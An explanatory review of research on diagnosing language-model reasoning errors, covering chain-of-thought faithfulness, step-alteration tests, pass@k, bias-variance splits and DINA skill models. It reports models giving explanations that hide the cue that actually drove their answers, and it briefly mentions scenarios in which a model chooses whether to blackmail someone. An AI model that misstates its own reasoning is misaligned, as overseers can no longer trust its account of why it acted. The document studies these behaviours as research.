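Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). One question asked whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. After ordinary examples, Claude wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer and answered "plausible". After the reordered examples, it wrote that the phrase is not common in soccer and probably refers to American football or golf, and chose (A), "implausible".

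Someone who saw only the second trace would conclude that Claude didn't know the soccer term, but the first trace shows that it did. The pattern in the examples had changed the answer, and Claude didn't mention the pattern in the second trace. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations for answers that matched such a bias, and only one mentioned the bias. In a smaller sample, 15 percent of the unfaithful explanations had no obvious errors, so checking those step by step would have found nothing wrong.

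Those traces still affected the answers. When the prompt contained a user's wrong suggestion and no worked examples, GPT-3.5 was right 39.5 percent of the time if it answered immediately, but only 23.3 percent if it wrote out steps first. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tracked a similar effect sentence by sentence in *Thought Branches*. They took traces that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned it, copied the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. A trace can therefore influence an answer without mentioning what led the model to it.

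Newer models that write long traces have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time, according to Jia and Mu's summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

### Altering one step

Influence is easier to test than faithfulness. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put a mistake into one step of a trace, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. Suppose a model solves the car problem like this:

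1. The outward leg takes 120 ÷ 60 = 2 hours.
2. The return leg takes 120 ÷ 40 = 3 hours.
3. The whole trip is 240 km in 5 hours.
4. The average speed is 240 ÷ 5 = 48 km/h.

The tester changes step 2 to "120 ÷ 40 = 6 hours" and deletes steps 3 and 4, since the model could otherwise copy 48 from them. If the model follows the altered step, it will add 2 and 6 to get 8 hours and answer 240 ÷ 8 = 30. It might instead correct the return time to 3 hours and answer 48. Or it might write "5 hours in total" without comment and answer 48.

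Six hours is a better choice than four because four would lead to 40, which is also the return speed and could appear for other reasons. The tester should also run several continuations from the unaltered step 2, because answers vary from run to run. If 14 of 20 altered continuations end in 30 and none of the unaltered ones do, the answer usually depends on the number in step 2.

To diagnose a wrong answer, the tester can reverse the procedure by correcting the suspect step, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. If the model then reaches the right answer much more often than when it continues from the faulty step, the faulty step contributed to the error. Most of the experiments below start from correct answers, so they support this use only indirectly.

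Lanham and colleagues found that how much models relied on their written steps varied widely. Writing out steps changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 percent on three sets of science questions. On seven of eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They suggest that the larger model could often predict the answer without the steps.

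### Influence and difficulty

Jia and Mu (September 2026) studied difficulty directly. They collected 7,691 problems that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had answered correctly in several steps. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks that earlier models found difficult). They altered one step early, midway or late in each trace and classified 21,238 continuations.

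| Problem set | Accuracy before any alteration | Ignored the altered step | Openly corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps matter more as a problem gets harder for the model. The table alone can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of the type of alteration, because they altered numbers in GSM8K and verbal claims in the other two sets. They therefore also tried verbal alterations to GSM8K, which led to a wrong answer in 6.5 percent of cases, and numerical alterations to multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, which did so in 64.5 percent. In a regression, difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the type of alteration for 0.8 percent.

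That split is less decisive than it looks. The difficulty scale ranked four problem sets, with multistep arithmetic at the top, yet verbal alterations to multistep arithmetic succeeded only 18.6 percent of the time, less often than on MMLU. Evidently, it also matters whether an alteration affects the calculation. Comparing subjects within MMLU is cleaner because the format and the alterations stay the same. The success rate there ranged from 7.5 percent on high-school psychology to 53.7 percent on global facts.

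The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, partly because the scoring sometimes misread answers. When two people labelled a random sample of continuations, the rates were 24 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, 15 percent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, which is the same order with smaller gaps. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar rise, from 12.4 percent on GSM8K to 65.5 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning seldom followed the altered step on any set, and least often on MMLU. All three models are far smaller than today's leading ones.

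Another September 2026 paper, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found a different pattern. They gave two Qwen3 models lists of facts about invented names and asked them to follow a chain of two to six links, writing down each name on the way. They altered steps either by editing the written name or by activation patching, which leaves the text alone and replaces the network's internal values at that name with values from a run where the name was different. They counted a step as influential only if the final answer changed to the name that followed from the altered step.

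In the 4-billion-parameter model, editing the text changed the answer as predicted 88.2 percent of the time, and patching did so 76.9 percent of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the written steps matter, especially on the shortest chains, where the gap was 20 points. Some of the gap may come from the limits of patching itself. When they patched the relevant fact in the prompt, which should give the largest effect patching can achieve, the answer changed only 83 percent of the time.

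With patching, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate stayed between 75 and 79 percent however long the chain was. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 68 percent on two links to 30 percent on six, whereas Jia and Mu's rates rose as problems got harder. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A model can often solve an easy word problem straight from the question, but in a lookup chain each link depends on the name found in the previous one. That would explain why the steps matter so much on short chains, but not why their influence faded in the smaller model as the chains grew longer. A tester can't assume that a model relies more on its steps when a problem is harder, and should test the specific model on the specific type of problem.

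### Correct steps and a wrong answer

*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) describes errors that a reader can catch without altering anything. Its Novel Operator Test uses logical operators, which take two true-or-false values and return one. Some have invented names, and the prompt defines each operator in a table. For example, ZENT returns True when exactly one of its inputs is True. If A is True, B is False and C is True, then A ZENT B is True, and applying ZENT to that result and C gives False. A problem's depth is the number of operations in its chain.

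At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. All 31 were reporting errors, in which Claude's steps were correct and the last one came out True, but it answered False. When Rao and colleagues showed Claude the 31 traces in new conversations and asked what value the last step had computed, it answered correctly every time. In a related run, a prompt that made Claude fill in the result of each operation cut its errors from 34 in 300 to none.

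An unfaithful trace of the kind Turpin and colleagues found is harder to spot than one whose steps contradict its answer, as Claude Sonnet 4's did. Claude 1.0's claims about soccer supported its wrong answer, so nothing looked out of place. Rao and colleagues call Claude Sonnet 4's traces both faithful and correct. They verified that the steps were correct, but they didn't alter any to see whether the answer depended on them. Every error was an answer of False that should have been True, so something other than the last step was probably biasing the answer towards False.

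The paper also calls the failure structural rather than random. The overall failure rate did stay at about 6 percent regardless of how much randomness was allowed in sampling. But when the 31 problems were rerun at the lowest randomness setting, only 46 percent went wrong again. The prompt may also have contributed. The standard version asked only for "True" or "False", while the version that removed the errors asked for working before the answer.

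Reporting errors, in which correct reasoning is followed by a wrong answer, seem rare in ordinary mathematics. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found them in at most 0.7 percent of runs on two standard problem sets. Some apparent cases are scoring mistakes. *Omanic* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 losing marks on open questions because it often buried its answer in long prose, where the scoring program missed it. Readers can catch such mistakes by checking the model's full output before diagnosing a reporting error.

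### When the model ignores an altered step

A model that answers 48 after reading "6 hours" may not have used step 2, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. It is often impossible to tell which from the text. Jia and Mu had a language model relabel the continuations that didn't end in a wrong answer, using four sets of instructions. The share labelled as ignoring the alteration ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on the instructions.

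Phan and colleagues think silent correction is common. They inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 and let the models continue reasoning. On grade-school problems, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 carried the error through to the end of the trace and then gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases. Some recoveries still occurred when they hid the question and left the model only the faulty trace, so disregarding the trace and solving the problem afresh cannot explain every recovery.

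In ordinary runs, the same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes, with a wrong trace leading to a right answer at most 1.9 percent of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) likewise reports no silently corrected errors in natural traces, except where the model had probably seen the problem in training. So a model that recovers from a planted error may still follow an error it makes itself, and a tester who relies on planted errors could wrongly conclude that the written steps don't affect the answer.

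### Edits the model would not have written

Planted errors may have less effect because they don't fit the text around them. Macar and colleagues tested this on scenarios in which a model decides whether to blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences or sentences from other traces barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. The effects were much larger when they had the model generate many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the desired meaning. A tester could do the same with the car problem by having the model rewrite step 2 many times and comparing the runs where it gets 3 hours with the runs where it gets something else. This won't work if the model gets 3 hours every time.

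Models don't seem to recognise most edits as tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that four open models did only modestly better than chance when told that someone might have edited their traces, and no better than chance without the warning. A model might still react to an odd step that it can't identify as an edit. Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading proprietary models, because their interfaces don't let users insert a partial trace. Someone diagnosing one of these models can paste the partial solution into the question instead, but the model may then treat it as someone else's work.

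An edit can also change a model's answer because the edited text states one. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the final third of worked solutions, and a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 76 points. After Garcia removed the line that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer line, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that answer in 63 to 100 percent of cases, while a 32-billion-parameter model did so in about 1 percent.

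This affects how to read Jia and Mu's results, because one of their alterations simply asserted a wrong answer. That alteration was the most effective on MMLU, at 31 percent, but in some of those cases the model may have just copied the answer. Contradicting a premise also worked more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU (32 percent against 8.5), so copying doesn't explain the whole difference between the two benchmarks. Garcia recommends first asking the question without any trace. If the model does just as well, then getting the same answer after altering a step is only weak evidence about how the model uses the trace.

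### Is the reasoning mainly latent?

Some researchers think a model's written steps are the wrong place to look for its reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) argues that reasoning happens mainly in the network's internal states and that the text reports only part of it. One rival view is that the model reasons through the written steps themselves. Another is that writing the steps helps because it gives the model more computation, regardless of what the words mean.

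Wang's case rests partly on studies in which a model's internal states indicate whether its answer will be right before the answer is written. In other studies, adjusting a few internal features improves reasoning without any written steps. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model's answer is often fixed well before the trace ends. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

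When a model commits to an answer early, the later steps did not produce it, but the earlier ones may have. Garcia found early commitment in less than 5 percent of cases. Activation patching also leaves open whether the written steps produced the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed internal states at the written names, so their result fits both a model that reasons through its text and one that reasons mainly internally.

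There is also evidence for the rival views. If a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the written steps determine the result. Wang cites tasks on which meaningless filler keeps much of the benefit of written steps, which supports the view that the extra computation helps. But Lanham and colleagues found no benefit when they replaced the steps with dots.

A decisive experiment would hold computation equal and compare three changes: giving a written step a different meaning, altering the corresponding internal state, and replacing the step with filler of the same length. Wang accepts that the latent view would weaken if changing the text repeatedly had the strongest effect, or if extra computation alone produced the same gains. Few existing studies hold computation equal, so it seems premature to call latent reasoning the default. A general verdict would have limited value for diagnosis,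 because the same Gemma model relied on its written steps far more for one kind of arithmetic than for another.

### Four combinations

A reader who has checked the steps and tested their influence can combine the results. A step is "influential" if altering it changes the answer as predicted, and "idle" if it does not.

| Trace | Influence | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Influential | The model used a suitable method on this problem. If the final answer contradicts the steps, it made a reporting error. |
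| Sound | Idle | The model can write out the method, but the answer may have come from somewhere else, such as memory. A right answer is weak evidence that it can use the method. A wrong one is still a reporting error, but the cause is unknown. |
| Unsound | Influential | The faulty step helped produce the answer. The reader can go on to ask whether it reflects a missing method, a selection error or an execution slip. |
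| Unsound | Idle | The written fault doesn't explain the answer, and the reader can't yet say whether the model has a sound method. |

A finding of "idle" is less certain than one of "influential", because a model that silently corrects an error would produce the same result. Even when the written steps are influential, something outside the trace may have caused the answer, as in the soccer question. If the prompt contains a suggested answer or a run of similar examples, the reader should remove it and ask again before concluding that the model lacks a method.

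## Repeating questions to separate random slips from stable errors

Asking again is the easiest way to find out whether an error was a random slip. Suppose a model answers 50 to the car problem, where the right answer is 48. If it answers 48 in 18 of 20 new conversations, the 50 was probably a random slip. If it answers 50 every time, the error has a consistent cause. The faulty line in a single trace can look the same in both cases.

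Repeating a question word for word shows only how much the answer varies from run to run. An equivalent variant changes the names, numbers or wording but still calls for the same method. For example, changing the speeds would show whether the model had memorised the answer 48.

Variants can also reveal the cause of a stable error. With speeds of 30 and 60 km/h, the correct average is 40, and averaging the two speeds gives 45. With 45 and 90 km/h, the correct average is 60, and averaging the speeds gives 67.5. A model that answers 50, 45 and 67.5 to the three versions is almost certainly averaging the speeds. Brown and VanLehn applied this test to bugs in subtraction.

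### One success may be a guess

Researchers often summarise repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A tester doesn't know p, but can make n attempts, count the c that succeed, and work out how many groups of k attempts contain no success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

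Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four contain no success, so pass@4 is about 67 percent.

Pass@k rises with k even when a model answers at random. Random picks among four options have a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason. Open-ended questions are harder to guess, but *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that lucky guesses can badly inflate pass@k even on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, because a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

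Most of a model's right answers can come from flawed steps even if sound steps succeed far more often. Suppose 5 percent of attempts use sound steps and are right 90 percent of the time, while the other 95 percent use flawed steps and are right 10 percent of the time. A thousand attempts would then produce 45 right answers from sound steps and 95 from flawed ones.

Rewarding a model for right final answers raises its success on a single attempt, but the untrained version often catches up in pass@k when k is large. Some researchers concluded that the training adds no new reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the untrained model reaches many of its right answers by accident, and pass@k still counts them. Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the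 answer is right and a second model accepts the reasoning steps. By that measure, the trained model they tested stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024.

The alternative depends on how well the judge detects errors. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each. Three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, accepted 93, 98 and 92 percent of the altered solutions, compared with 93, 98 and 90 percent of the originals. Acceptance also barely changed when the last quarter of the reasoning was missing, which is harder to excuse than overlooking a changed number that could pass for a typing error. A tester who finds one success among many failures should therefore read the successful trace rather than rely on a judge's approval.

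### Splitting error into bias and variance

The failures are informative too, because they may agree with one another or scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. The paper is mainly about whether very capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently, but separating bias from variance works just as well for ordinary mistakes. Its main measure is error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the errors are perfectly consistent.

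The table applies one version of the formula to a multiple-choice question where A is right. It scores each answer as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, then adds up the squared differences.

| Model's answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
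| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about a model's attitude to matters such as being shut down. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on those two benchmarks includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness in sampling.

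Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every kind of task. Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Compared with smaller models, their errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy.

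In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They take this to mean that larger networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. This resembles having a method but making slips in applying it, although the experiment used a toy task and networks with at most 5 million parameters.

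Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts. Allowing more reasoning also reduced incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The study did not investigate what causes the scatter. Long reasoning gives a model more chances to slip, but a model may also write at length because it has no good approach and keeps trying different ones. Thirty answers per question gave stable averages over a whole question set, but may not do so for a single question, which is usually all that someone diagnosing a wrong analysis has.

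### What scattered and repeated errors can mean

Scattered answers suggest slips, but they can also come from guessing or from choosing between methods at random, so the tester has to read several traces to tell these cases apart. A model that applies a sound method with occasional lapses will be right on some attempts and wrong in different ways on others. The table shows that a model guessing among four options has the same error-incoherence as one that is right half the time. A model that chooses between methods at random may divide total distance by total time in half its attempts at the car problem and average the speeds in the rest. Its answers then vary, but every error is a selection error.

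A stable error is strong evidence against a random slip. Even a model that slips on half its attempts would fail five independent attempts in a row only about 3 percent of the time. The explanations that remain are quite different from one another:

- The model has no valid method, and falls back on the same substitute every time.
- It has one, but something in the question regularly leads it to choose another. Rewording the question may change the answer.
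- It chooses a suitable method and carries it out wrongly in the same way each time, like the pupil who added every carry twice.

An error can also be stable in one respect and random in another. Claude Sonnet 4's reporting errors on logic problems always went in the same direction, but many disappeared when Rao and colleagues reran the problems.

### Equivalent problems with very different scores

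Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* how much a tester can miss by repeating only one version of a problem. They told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister.

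| Version | What the question says about Alice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

GPT-4 answered each version 60 times under each of several prompts. It was right nearly every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3. These results were far from random, although its 48 percent average across versions looks like that of a model that slips about half the time. The results of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also varied widely between versions, and most of the other models rarely got any version right. The versions differ in whether brothers or sisters come first as well as in the numbers, so the numbers may not be the only cause, but neither difference should matter to a model that has the method.

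Three control questions kept the family and changed what the model had to work out:

- "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" tests whether the model can follow family relations.
- "How many siblings does Alice have?" adds a simple sum.
- "How many girls are there in total?" requires the model to count Alice as a girl and add one to the number of her sisters, which is the same sum as in the original question.

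Models that had failed on the original did well on all three controls, and the large swings mostly disappeared. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models could do the component operations but failed to recognise the same structure in each version. The controls make faulty arithmetic or misread numbers an unlikely explanation, but none of them tests whether a model can look at the family from the brother's position, which may be where the models failed.

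GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly from start to finish, so it may have had a suitable procedure that some wordings did not trigger. Its failures would then be selection errors. It may equally have had no general procedure, only habits that happened to work for some versions of the problem. Either way, it did not have a method for the whole class of problems without help, although a tester who tried only version 4 would have concluded that it did.

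The wrong answers usually clustered on one number, so a majority vote would not have helped. Some of the weakest models' few right answers came from mistakes that happened to cancel out. The researchers found these answers by reading the responses and marked them as wrong.

Success on every version can mislead too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem was published, did well on all four versions but badly on a closely related problem in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original problem had leaked into its training data. To test whether a leak could explain these results, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples made from the original template. Its success rate rose from near zero to nearly perfect on most versions, but it still did badly on the problem with Alice and Bob. A model that succeeds on variants of a single template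 may therefore have learned only the template.

Models trained to write long reasoning did better on average, but many had the same weakness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition and 59 percent on a version of the Alice problem about friends. A smaller model trained on R1's output scored 73 percent on the competition and 0.3 percent on the friends problem. The stronger o1-preview varied much less. These scores are a poor guide to current models, because all the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse. The design is still worth copying. Someone with 20 attempts to use will usually learn more from trying five versions four times each than from trying one version 20 times. At least one of the versions should come from a different template.

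### Estimating mastery from slips and guesses

Designers of school tests have long had to infer a pupil's skills from a mixture of right and wrong answers. A standard tool is the DINA model ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"). It starts from a skill matrix (test designers call it a Q-matrix), which records the skills each problem requires. Here is a small one for questions about speed.

| Problem | Find a time from distance and speed | Divide total distance by total time |
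|---|---|---|
| How long does it take to drive 120 km at 60 km/h? | 1 | 0 |
| What is the average speed of a 240 km trip that takes 5 hours? | 0 | 1 |
| What is the average speed of a 120 km drive at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h? | 1 | 1 |

The "and" in the name means that a pupil needs every skill marked 1, and strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. The "noise" comes from the slip rate *s* and the guess rate *g*:

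chance of a right answer = 1 − *s*, if the pupil has every required skill
chance of a right answer = *g*, if the pupil lacks any of them

Each problem has its own slip and guess rates. From many pupils' answers, a program estimates these rates along with each pupil's skills.

The same reasoning works for a single language model. Suppose that it solves one of four equivalent problems, and that before the test the tester thought it equally likely to have the required skills or not. If the answers are independent and the four problems share the same rates, then

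chance of mastery = (1 − *s*)*s*³ ÷ [(1 − *s*)*s*³ + *g*(1 − *g*)³]

| Slip rate | Guess rate | (1 − *s*)*s*³ | *g*(1 − *g*)³ | Chance of mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0009 | 0.1024 | about 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0625 | 0.0188 | about 77% |

Both rows show one success in four attempts. In the first row, a model with the skills would hardly ever fail three times out of four, while a guesser would often succeed once. In the second, slips are common and lucky guesses are rare, so the one success is much stronger evidence than the three failures. A tester therefore can't conclude much from one success in four without some idea of how often a skilled model slips and how often a guess succeeds.

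### DINA applied to 2,765 models

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, estimated these rates for language models. They began with the results of 4,491 models on 1,324 of the hardest problems in the MATH set and removed the models and problems with success rates below 5 percent. That left 2,765 models and 903 problems, with an average success rate of 26 percent.

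No skill matrix existed for so many problems, so Liu and colleagues had a program group them by the similarity of their text and solutions. This produced 28 groups, each standing for one skill. They then used the models' answers to revise the matrix. For example, the program had placed a problem about the shortest distance from the origin to a curve under "range of functions", based on its text. The revision added "solve equations", a skill that the solution also needs.

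The average guess rate was 0.15 and the average slip rate was apparently 0.53. The paper's notation is inconsistent, because its formula uses the same letter for the chance of success given mastery, which would make the slip rate 0.47. But the parameter was higher on problems that fewer models solved, as expected of a slip rate. With slip and guess rates of 0.53 and 0.15, one success in four attempts gives a 43 percent chance of mastery.

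A slip rate of 0.53 means that models that DINA classifies as having all the required skills still failed about half the time. This rate may overstate how many of their failures on familiar material are slips, because DINA counts every unexplained failure by these models as a slip, including failures caused by a skill that is missing from the matrix. Many of the 28 skills are broad topics, such as "circles and angles", and a model can know a good deal about circles without having the method that a particular problem needs.

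The skill profiles also added little to the overall ranking of models, because a model's average mastery closely tracked its success rate (rank correlation 0.96). The profiles are more useful for comparing skills. Average mastery of a skill ranged from 0.31 for modular arithmetic to 0.50 for problems about constraints on whole numbers.

### How far the assumptions hold

DINA treats each skill as all or nothing. GPT-4's results on the Alice problem don't fit this assumption, because the model was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another that needs the same skills. An average slip rate of about one half would hide this difference. Extensions of DINA allow partial mastery, but they have more parameters to estimate.

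It also assumes that answers are independent once the skills are known. Repeated attempts at one problem often break this assumption. Imagine a model that has the skills but always fails half the versions of a problem and always solves the rest. Its slip rate across versions is 0.5, so the formula gives it a 6 percent chance of failing four attempts in a row. If all four attempts use the same version, the real chance is 50 percent. Four such failures are therefore much weaker evidence of a missing skill than the formula implies. Liu and colleagues' data have a similar problem across models, since many of the 2,765 models share a base model and probably some of its errors.

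The skill matrix may be wrong as well. For *Applying cognitive diagnostic models to mechanics concept inventories* (Le, Nissen and colleagues, 2025), three physics specialists wrote the matrices for three tests that 19,889 students had taken. DINA flagged 26 of the 306 entries as doubtful, and the specialists agreed to change 13 of them. After the corrections, DINA still fitted one of the three tests poorly, and more flexible models didn't solve the problem. A matrix of 28 skills that a program derived from text and answers calls for more caution, since these tests were short, covered only four skills, and had matrices in which experts had checked every entry.

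Finally, the data must distinguish one set of parameters from another, which data from a single problem can't do. If half of all models have the required skills, a slip rate of 0.5 and a guess rate of 0.02 predict 26 percent right answers. If only a tenth have them, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.19 also predict 26 percent. Telling these cases apart takes many problems with overlapping skills, including some that test each skill alone.

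Liu and colleagues cite a proof that their kind of estimate becomes accurate as the data grow, but the proof requires every possible combination of skills to occur among the models. With 28 skills there are more than 268 million combinations, so 2,765 models can't meet this condition. The estimated skill matrix may still be accurate, because their simulations broke the same condition and recovered the matrix almost perfectly. Recovering the skills of individual models was harder. With 30 skills, 1,000 problems, and slip and guess rates of 0.3, the program got a model's complete profile right only about 61 percent of the time. The real data had fewer problems and a smaller gap between skilled and unskilled models, and real models, unlike the simulated ones, may not follow DINA's rules.

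A tester with only a handful of answers from one model can't use them to estimate both the guess rate and the slip rate. The guess rate has to come from the question's format, and the slip rate from similar problems that the model usually solves. The tester should repeat the calculation with several plausible values for these rates. If the chance of mastery varies widely, such as from 1 to 77 percent, the tester needs more attempts, preferably on new versions of the problem.

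## Asking about the method, then testing its use

A tester can also ask the model which method suits a problem, then see whether it uses that method. A model that gets the car problem wrong may still correctly explain that average speed is total distance divided by total time. It might have the method and have misapplied it, or it might have memorised a sentence about average speed that plays no part in how it solves problems.

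### The paired test

In a paired test, the tester asks about the method in one conversation and sets a problem that needs it in another. The question can ask for a statement ("How do you find the average speed of a trip with several legs?") or for a judgement ("A car covers equal distances at two speeds. Can I average them?"). The conversations have to be separate, because a method that the model has just written out would act as a hint. The tester repeats this for many methods and counts the four combinations of results. These counts are invented:

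| | Uses the method correctly | Uses it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| States the method correctly | 60 | 30 |
| States it wrongly | 2 | 8 |

A third of the correct statements were followed by a failure in use. That figure means little without the bottom row, where eight of the ten wrong statements were followed by a failure. In this test, a correct statement is a good sign of correct use but no guarantee. If only three of the ten wrong statements had been followed by a failure, the statements would have been almost useless for predicting use.

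The bottom left cell is not always small. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which outside tools a task needed, and separately recorded which tools they called. The tasks included 398 that needed no tools. GPT-5 judged this correctly for 94 percent of them but avoided tools on only 59 percent, so it judged correctly and acted wrongly on 36 to 41 percent. GPT-4o judged correctly for 24 percent and avoided tools on 46 percent, so it acted correctly despite a wrong judgement on at least 22 percent. But unneeded tool calls are often harmless. Qwen3-max solved 96 percent of these tasks even though it avoided tools on only 19 percent.

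### Correct definitions and faulty use

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known paired test of this kind in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to classify examples of each concept, generate new examples under set constraints, and edit examples to make them fit the concept or stop fitting it.

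The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they were wrong about 28 percent of the time when classifying and 40 percent of the time when generating or editing. The failure rate for classifying is reported as 0.55 because it is doubled so that 1 means chance performance on a yes-or-no question.

The study's data can't fill in the bottom row of the paired table. Seven models each defined 32 concepts, and only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong. Some of the recorded failures may also be disagreements about labels, since the psychology examples were Reddit posts and whether a post shows a given bias is partly a matter of opinion.

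### What a correct definition shows

Mancoridis and colleagues call these failures misunderstandings, and their argument starts from how people get concepts wrong. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, a function that sorts every possible example into valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. People go wrong in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misinterpretations. The paper calls the smallest such set of questions a keystone:

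if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of legend, if it passes the keystone but its interpretation still differs from f*. It seems right that if models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, an exam that works for people may not work for models. But the experiment also assumes that a correct definition is a keystone.

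The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* rejects this premise because students memorise definitions and standard problem types to pass exams. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that a student who can state the quadratic formula may have to apply it a few times before we believe they understand it. They therefore tried larger keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found that performance on further questions improved only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten more questions right, and a model that gets one question in twenty wrong would get all ten right only 60 percent of the time. Their support for the claim that people would not fail in these ways also consists of examples rather than results from people who took the same tests.

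The formal definition doesn't allow for slips either. It assigns each person or model one fixed function, so under this definition a poet who miscounts a syllable once doesn't have the correct interpretation of a haiku.

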